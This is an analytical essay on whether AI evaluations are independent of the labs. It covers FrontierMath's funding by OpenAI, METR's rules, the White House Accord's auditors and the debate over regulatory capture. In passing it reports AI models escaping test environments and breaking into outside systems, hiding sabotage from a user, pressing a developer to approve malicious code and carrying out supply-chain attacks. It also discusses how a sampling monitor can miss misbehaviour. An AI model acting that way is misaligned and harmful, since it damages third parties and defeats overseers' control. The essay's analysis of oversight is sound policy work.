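The clearest account of what a lab received for funding an evaluation is about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. No government was involved. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, created the benchmark and paid mathematicians to contribute problems, reportedly about $300 to $1,000. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot. For the full benchmark, Epoch approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

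Epoch AI made the terms public in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after contributors and other researchers began asking questions.

| Point in the agreement | Terms |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI commissioned | 300 problems |
| Who owns them | OpenAI |
| What OpenAI may see | Problems and solutions for 250; problems without solutions for the other 50 |
| What Epoch may do | Test any company's model and publish the results |
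| What Epoch may not do | Share problems or answers with others without OpenAI's written permission |
| Who decided when Epoch could name OpenAI publicly | OpenAI |

Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive it in time, and the first version of its paper did not mention OpenAI. The best models then solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which it said had solved about 25%. Epoch had received permission shortly before the announcement, and it updated its paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. This became public in January 2025, after o3's result had made news.

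For about six weeks, readers had reason to think the benchmark was independent of every lab, and OpenAI controlled when they would learn otherwise. The delay would have mattered much less if OpenAI had funded the benchmark without getting access to the answers.

Epoch relied partly on trust to limit what OpenAI did with the solutions. In a reply in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. OpenAI had apparently had the problems for a few months at most.

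A lab that promises not to train on the problems could still use them in other ways, such as running several versions of a model on them and announcing the one that did best. Suppose it has ten equally good versions, each able to solve about a quarter of 250 problems. Chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of up to √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250), or 2.7 percentage points. The best of ten typically beats the average by about one and a half standard deviations, so the lab would gain roughly four points by choosing it. That would help in a close comparison, but it cannot explain a jump from 2% to 25%. Either the model was much better at mathematics or it had learned from the problems, and outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it was better at mathematics.

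Epoch planned to check OpenAI's results with the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In its LessWrong reply, Epoch described a hold-out set that OpenAI had not seen and that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Epoch later clarified that it was still finalising the set, so it could not have used it to verify the December result. OpenAI would also get the questions, which its own mathematicians could try to solve. Because the set is small, a model that scored 25% on the other 250 problems would have to score about 13 percentage points lower on these 50 before anyone could confidently rule out chance, by the same arithmetic as for held-out hacking tasks.

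Epoch did use its freedom to publish, even though the result was awkward for its funder, OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%, far below the December figure. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap did not show that OpenAI had cheated.

Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Epoch first explained that it had been "contractually limited" in what it could say, but according to the clarification, the agreement did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told contributors the fact most likely to affect their decision to take part. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent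 math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, who admitted that the group should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems".

Epoch then changed its disclosure rules. It promised to let contributors see information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without waiting to be asked. It also contacted existing contributors individually. The ownership terms did not change. A rival lab can ask Epoch to test its model, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to study the problems as OpenAI can.

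Epoch AI also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned harder problems to extend the benchmark. The benchmark's hardest set, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the best models, so it now matters much less who has seen its answers.

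### How outside testers limit a lab's influence

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tries to take no money from the labs. It is funded by donations and refuses any "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". As worded, this rule would allow a gift from a former employee or from an investor who still holds shares in a lab. METR's conflict-of-interest policy may cover such cases. METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and to disclosing, in its reports assessing companies, any that remain.

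METR refuses fees from labs but accepts help in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with it on pilot risk assessments and given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a lab stopped supplying tokens, METR could buy them for models already on sale, but not for unreleased ones. Refusing fees protects METR from losing income when it criticises a lab, but the lab could still withdraw access.

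That access depends partly on confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with labs and its funding as well as technical details. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This gives labs a reason to trust METR with their secrets, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake or a lab pressuring the team.

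METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* illustrates its rules on review by developers. METR examined the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence for use in the public report. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing fact out of the public report. But METR would still know the fact when it formed its opinion, and it could tell readers that it was relying on evidence they could not see, as it did in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

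OpenAI described its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). It offers to pay them, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews what testers want to publish, to protect confidential information and check facts.

The promise about payment rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but it does not help a small firm that fears losing its next contract. METR's refusal of fees protects better against that. But few organisations could raise enough in donations to work as METR does, and a rule against all payment would probably leave some models with no outside tester. As a reasonable compromise, a lab could commit to several years of work in advance, so that the tester could deliver bad news early without risking the rest of its income.

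The developer can read a draft under either arrangement, which is useful because it can correct errors and may spot a detail that would help an attacker. What the developer can do when it objects matters more. A lab that can remove evidence has much more power than one that can only comment, and a lab that can stop the whole report has more than either, even if it never does so.

In December 2025, a group of evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum with a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency. The standard is meant to stop labs from choosing whichever tester asks for the least, but a lab can still hire a tester who does not follow it.

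### Lab money in a British research fund

The UK institute's Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the project offers grants, computing resources from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and venture capital for commercial work. Other early backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and two British public research funders.

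OpenAI joined the UK's coalition in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, and the company gives the figure as $7.5 million. Microsoft and others also contributed, and UK AISI announced £12 million of new funding in all, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI therefore supplied almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. Its grant was three quarters the size of the annual budget that ABC News reported for the American institute.

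The British institute leads the project and announced its first 60 awards at the same time as the new funding. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official listing for applicants. The project has now funded more than 60 projects, which works out at an average of no more than about £450,000 each. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant, so the money does not pass directly from OpenAI to the researchers.

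The project's expert advisory board initially included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, as well as Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. Kolter is a respected researcher on the security of AI models and joined more than six months before OpenAI gave any money, so he was not appointed in return for the grant. But a director of one funder was still in a position to advise on research that could help or embarrass the company. The usual remedy, recusal from decisions that affect the adviser's own company, works less well here because almost any good result on alignment affects OpenAI.

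The fund gives its backers little direct influence over government testing. It pays for research by outsiders, and contributing to it gives backers no say in how the institute tests their models. The institute published unwelcome findings on GPT-6 Astra in September despite OpenAI's grant.

The labs' contributions could also influence the institute more subtly. One of its programmes would shrink noticeably if the labs stopped contributing, and its managers will know this when they have something critical to publish. Researchers who receive credits from Anthropic may also find it convenient to run their experiments on Claude, so a lab's gift can influence which models researchers study. This does not obviously favour Anthropic, since it could even make Claude the most thoroughly criticised model.

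### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the American government asked labs to pay for outside scrutiny on a larger scale. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord sets out voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the American institute, did not sign.

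The Accord followed a series of security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, part of OpenAI's problem was that people inside the company had seen the danger but nobody with enough authority had acted.

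The text is short, about a page plus signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
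3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer is the most promising response to what the Times reported, because a warning would reach directors who do not run the company day to day. Its effectiveness depends on how independent those directors are and whether the auditor can contact them without going through management.

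Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. At the same event, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for somebody from outside to get into such complex models, although the Accord relies on outside auditors. The Accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the heads of Meta and Anthropic, both described it as a start. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

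The September text had no deadlines. Officials from the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines with the six companies on 3 December, when SpaceX was listed in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published that evening.

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
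| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord | January 2027 |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the last is only an aim. Hiring an auditor is also a modest commitment, since a company can meet it by signing a contract on December 31. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

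### Who will control the auditors

The companies will hire the auditors, so unless they agree otherwise, they will choose and pay them and negotiate what they examine. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the Accord names no auditors. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a nonprofit such as METR, and these would do quite different jobs.

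The outsider's job is slightly unclear. Under the September text, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), a Reuters report, describes companies forming an internal team and hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is a larger task and would require continuing access to the model. The statement may have combined the team's and the auditor's roles in one sentence.

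The difference matters because a control can work as designed and still miss most of the danger. Suppose a company's standard requires a monitor to read a random 5% of the sessions in which a model can reach the internet. The auditor confirms that it does and accurately reports that the control is working. If the model misbehaved in nine sessions, the monitor would have about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of reading at least one of them. An auditor instructed only to check compliance would have no reason to look for the misbehaviour, which an evaluator who tested the model directly might find.

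The Accord also has the companies meet regularly to develop standards and best practices for the industry. Each company must write its own minimum internal standards, which are due a month after its deadline for hiring an auditor. Hiring the auditor first could be useful if the auditor comments on the draft standards. But an auditor who helps to write a standard will later have to judge how well it works. The UK institute faces the same difficulty when it helps to repair a safeguard.

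Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, made several of these criticisms in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In Desai's example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent review of the assessors' own quality.

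Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and strict rules on qualifications would favour firms like it. Three days later, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor with a similar commercial interest, made a similar request. The criticism of the Accord is still correct. The commercial interest is more of a reason to be careful about the remedy, because accreditation built around accounting and cybersecurity could exclude researchers who know more about how models behave. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies somebody to assess everything.

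A legal framework would settle many of these points, as it does in financial auditing. American companies also pay their financial auditors, so an audit is not worthless just because the company paid for it.

| | Audit of a listed American company's accounts | Safety audit under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | An independent committee of the board, by law | The company, with no rule on who inside it decides |
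| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Who writes the standards | Bodies outside the company | The companies |
| Who receives the auditor's report | Investors and the public | The independent board committee |
| Who inspects the auditor | A public oversight board | Nobody named so far |

The Accord's board committee resembles the one in the first column, except that the Accord doesn't clearly let it choose or dismiss the auditor whose reports it receives. If management keeps that power, the auditor will have to criticise the people who decide whether to renew its contract.

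It is also unclear whether anyone outside the company will see the reports. The public terms do not require an auditor to send them to the White House, the American testing institute, the NSA or the UK institute. A company could announce in January that an independent auditor had examined its controls, and readers could not learn what the auditor concluded. It is also unclear what an auditor should do if the board ignores a serious danger the auditor has found.

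The companies could settle several of these questions in the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December. They could have the board committee appoint the auditor for a fixed term, and allow the auditor to publish the audit's scope and main findings and give the full report to the government's testers. None of this needs a new law, and if one company accepted these terms, the other five would find it harder to refuse them.

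## Whether shared design amounts to capture

Critics of joint testing often warn of regulatory capture, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reserve the term for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Neither a single bad decision nor favourable government treatment that the industry did nothing to bring about meets that definition. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) summarises their idea more loosely, requiring only that a regulator advance an industry's interests in place of the public's.

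Neither testing institute is a regulator, so Carpenter and Moss's definition has to be extended to cover evaluations. That makes more sense than adopting the broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him as counting any process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This covers a testing body, but it would also cover an Anthropic engineer who tells the testers that a prompt is broken. The public interest is fairly easy to identify here, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the UK institute the job of providing "publicly accountable evaluations".

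Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts what capture would look like in American AI policy. The researchers accept that industry has a legitimate role in policymaking, and use "capture" to mean that companies co-opt the rules to put private welfare above public welfare. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and nine named information management. The interviews covered AI policy in general and recorded the experts' concerns, but did not measure how often capture happens.

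### Incentives and shared outlook

An industry can influence officials by changing what they stand to gain or what they believe. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of the first. As *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains it, a rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies and cost each citizen very little, so the companies put far more effort into influencing it than citizens do. Agencies also recruit from the industries they oversee, and their staff may hope to go back, which adds to the effect.

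In AI testing, an institute wants access to the next model, and a tester may want a job at the company that makes it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. A move to a lab would therefore usually mean a raise.

The other kind of influence, which needs no reward, is what the law professor James Kwak called cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Officials adopt an industry's view of the world because they share its background, admire its people or talk to them every day. Testers and lab researchers often trained in the same university departments, and some of them were in daily contact during the safeguard testing of 2025. A tester with that background might sincerely believe that sabotage by AI models matters more than discrimination in hiring, and discrimination could then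 drop off the agenda without anyone at a lab asking for it.

von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes why this is hard to avoid. Regulators may need to be close to the labs to foresee new risks, but if companies become the only judges of what regulators know, the result is "informational capture". Rules about gifts and later employment would do little about that. Reviewers from other fields might do more, and Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in civil society as well as in government.

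### The argument in three premises

The case that joint testing leads to capture depends on three claims:

1. The institute depends on the lab for access.
2. That dependence changes what the institute tests or says.
3. The change favours the lab over the public.

All three could be true even if no lab intended the result. That would count as capture under the looser definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's. If any of the three is false, the labs may still have too much influence, but this argument doesn't show it.

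#### Dependence on the labs

The evidence that the institutes depend on the labs is strong, at least before a model's release. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the UK institute cannot make a company engage with it and can only advise a developer to reduce a risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when government and company assessments of a model differ. The institutes depend less on the labs after release, and the labs also need the institutes' classified knowledge and credibility.

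Part of the British institute's apparent dependence on labs is dependence on the US government. *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access. Two months later, the White House asked labs to hold back models from Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to take on more work that requires no privileged access, such as helping to set requirements for British companies that assess AI. That would make it less dependent on access that the labs or the White House can withhold. Outsiders have no record of how often a lab has refused, delayed or shortened a test.

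#### Effects on the tests and reports

Two episodes suggest that dependence on labs has affected the UK institute's work. It narrowed its agenda after talking to industry, and it anonymised its first results while most leading labs were still withholding their unreleased models. But there is no evidence that a lab asked for either decision, and each has an ordinary explanation.

Critical reports count against the claim of capture, though some are less critical than they seem. When the UK institute announced that Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models, its warning also advertised the model. The institute has also published findings that a model hid sabotage from a user and that one pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. These findings are better evidence against capture, because no lab wants its customers to read such things about its models.

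The order of events in 2026 suggests that the institute was not trading silence for access. On 4 August it published its report on Mythos 5's misbehaviour. On 1 September Anthropic released its next model without letting the institute test it first. The White House's policy is a likelier reason than retaliation, but the institute had still lost access soon after embarrassing a lab. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September, when it perhaps had little left to lose. By 23 October it had its access back, and so had something to lose, but it still published an explanation of the Mythos 5 incident that differed from Anthropic's.

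Readers can't tell from these reports what the institute left out. Suppose two institutes each publish four critical findings in a year, but one had only four, while the other had twelve and dropped eight after calls from the labs. To tell the institutes apart, readers would need a list of planned tests, a list of completed ones, and the drafts that went to the labs for comment.

Even the published evidence about the American institute is limited. As far as is known, it has not published a report of its own on an American model since December 2024. Capture could explain this, but so could an order from the institute's superiors to stop publishing.

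#### Who gains from the changes

Labs sometimes influence tests in ways that make their own models look worse. A lab that wanted to soften a result would have little reason to supply a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, or to explain how the model calls tools. Repairs made after a test can also benefit everyone, as when OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

In other cases the lab seems to gain more than the public. In the safeguard tests of 2025, OpenAI's own policy defined biological misuse, and the labs decided which weaknesses to make public. Britain also narrowed its institute's remit that year, which took attention away from biased outputs, where an official report could have been awkward for every lab. But ministers announced that change and gave their own reasons for it, and there is no public evidence that companies requested it.

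A lab's support for a government testing institute is not good evidence for or against capture. OpenAI called for a stronger US institute in June 2026. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework covered preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal one, in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or which organisations would do the assessments. A company might want a strong federal tester because it cares about safety, because one tester is easier to satisfy than fifty states, or both.

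The record therefore shows that the arrangement is open to capture, but not that the labs have captured the UK institute. The best evidence against capture is the institute's publicly documented behaviour.

### The case for legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, wants legislation to end the testing institutes' dependence on the labs. Its *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations, reported that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the pre-release access it had requested. Even when developers gave access, testers could usually only send prompts, and they risked a "bait-and-switch", in which the company later sells a version that behaves differently from the one they tested.

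Many evaluators said that current tests suit companies better than the public or regulators, because commercial incentives favour measuring performance and reputational risk. The institute compared this with medicine, where drug companies help regulators choose what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug can be sold. An AI company, by contrast, can release a model even if the testers object.

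The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to let the UK institute and other regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and block releases that appeared too unsafe. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry might pay through fees or levies. By July 2026 it had published a report proposing a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appeared. The report praised the UK institute's technical ability but called it disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

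The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but opposes turning the testing institute into a regulator, arguing that this would threaten the body's standing as a trusted, independent technical organisation. It also recommends that Parliament leave details such as thresholds and model access to expert authorities, because a statute would be too slow to keep up with the technology.

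The concern about trust is that engineers might be less candid. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily require an engineer to mention a hunch about where the safeguards are weak. If the tester could immediately block a release, the engineer would probably consult a lawyer before sharing that hunch. Disputes over what the law required could also use up the few weeks available for testing.

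These costs are real but probably manageable, since drug companies discuss trial design with a regulator that can refuse to approve their drugs. A separate regulator would also help, although engineers would be less forthcoming if they knew the testers passed everything on to it. Jurisdiction is a harder problem for Britain, because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, which could respond to a demand for access by leaving Britain out of a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of selling in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people, and coordinating with the US and EU. Ministers seem less confident that the companies would value that market enough to comply.

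Legal powers would leave much of the capture problem in place, since Stigler was writing about agencies that already had them. A tester who could demand access to any model might still hope for a job at the lab or share the lab's view of which risks matter.

### Control by the White House

A rival explanation of the American record is that the White House, not the labs, controls the institute. The most detailed account is a November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, and it has no permanent director. It has lost two directors this year, the first within days of being hired, and the head of NIST now also fills the post. Two unnamed sources told the AP that the White House has also asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

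Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, suggests the change began earlier. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help run the institute. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men.

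This explanation fits most of the evidence better than capture by the labs does. Officials, reportedly including Cairncross, ordered the June halt in publication, asked for tests of Chinese models and asked Britain to wait its turn. There is no public sign that a lab sought any of these. The administration also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which a government serving that company would be unlikely to do. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October people in Washington had come to see AI's leaders as a growing political liability.

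But an industry can also exert influence through a president's staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days to review a model. According to media reports it cites, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, was instrumental in delaying the order and dropped his opposition once the period became 30 days. The Brennan Center also notes that some developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. The directive against Anthropic apparently followed a tip from another company. If so, one company's information helped take a competitor's product off the market, and the argument about access doesn't cover that kind of industry influence.

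Pressure can also come from outside the AI labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, media companies and many other groups, any of which might try to sway a central regulator. An institute that reports to politicians is exposed to pressure from whichever of these groups the politicians listen to.

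Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings in deference to the tech industry. Others thought being closer to President Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

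The optimistic view is plausible, because an office with $10 million would benefit from a powerful patron. A lack of money can itself lead to capture, since an office that can't pay for its own tests or computing time will rely more on what the labs offer. But the office's prominence inside the government doesn't help outsiders if its findings stay there, and the AP report identifies no new money so far.

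Britain's institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026 and afterwards published critical reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so working close to the head of government does not have to silence a testing body. But British ministers had less reason than the White House to protect the two American companies behind those models. An equally critical report on a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be stronger evidence.

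### The dispute between Amodei and Sacks

The word "capture" entered a public dispute at the end of November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, and auditing. It would also embed evaluators in the labs, limit AI self-improvement, and slow frontier development. Companies now accept outside testing voluntarily, and the legislation would make it mandatory. The government could also block training or release, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

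Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that compliance costs are fixed, so big labs with a single family of models can afford them, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks uses "capture" to mean that large companies use regulation to keep out smaller ones. The worry about joint testing is instead that companies use their closeness to the testers to make regulation, or the tests behind it, too lenient.

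| | Sacks's meaning | The meaning in debates about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Smaller competitors | The public |
| What goes wrong | The rules cost too much to follow | The tests or reports are too lenient |
| Likely sign | Start-ups give up or sell themselves | Weaknesses go unreported |
| Usual remedy | Fewer rules, or exemptions | Testers with more independence and power |

Both meanings have a respectable history, and Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it limits competition. But the two meanings call for opposite remedies. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared too little regulation, while Sacks fears too much, so people who agree that capture is a danger can disagree completely about Amodei's plan.

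The fixed-cost argument is sound in principle. To use invented figures, a $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab earning $20 billion and 40% from a company earning $50 million. Exempting small companies solves this, and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal did so. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). Most of the custom models Sacks had in mind would be exempt. The proposal could still cover a well-funded newcomer with no revenue, and Sacks could fairly object that a future government might lower the limits. VandeHei and Allen note the opposite risk, that small models which anyone can download and alter may have few safeguards.

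Two other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals: states could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both would cost Anthropic money, but they don't prove that the plan is disinterested, since a company ahead of its competitors may benefit from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related point about Amodei's earlier essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all.

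Sacks's preference is open to that objection. In September he said it was up to developers to make sure their technology was safe and called the fears about it a "panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). That would spare start-ups the cost of compliance but leave the labs in charge of access, design, interpretation and publication. Amodei's plan could also fail under the second meaning. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have governments and industry jointly set standards for the independent evaluators and ensure they were funded. If the labs wrote most of those standards, a compulsory test might be no stricter than a voluntary one.

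### Evidence that would help to settle the question

Most of the evidence that would establish capture is in private correspondence, but it is possible to say what it would look like.

| Observation | What it would suggest | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| An institute drops a test at a lab's request, without a technical or security reason | Capture | No known case, and no list of planned tests |
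| A report becomes milder after a lab reviews it, without new evidence | Capture | No drafts |
| A lab cuts access after a critical report, and later reports are gentler | Capture | The UK institute lost access for a time, but its later reports stayed critical |
| An institute publishes a serious finding over a lab's objection | Independence from the lab | Critical findings, but no record of objections |
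| An outside team with the same access repeats the tests and agrees with the report | Independence from the lab | Only tests on public tasks are easy to repeat |
| Officials stop a report that the lab was willing to see published | Control by the executive | A reported general halt in June 2026, but no named report |

Some signs of capture would be easy to misread. A lab has no reason to point out mistakes in its favour, so even an honest review would produce mostly changes that make the model look safer. If 15 of the 18 changes made to a report after a lab's review were of this kind, a reader would still have to check whether the lab supported each request with evidence and whether the institute turned any down. A report that never changed might also be a bad sign, if the institute had softened it before the lab saw it.

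Influence through a shared outlook would leave no such trail. One way to look for it would be to have two groups plan tests for the same model, one from the institute and one made up of public-health officials, criminal investigators and others who have never worked with a lab. If the second group kept planning tests for serious risks that the institute had left out, and the institute could not explain the omissions, that would be evidence of a blind spot, even if every email between the institute and the labs was proper.
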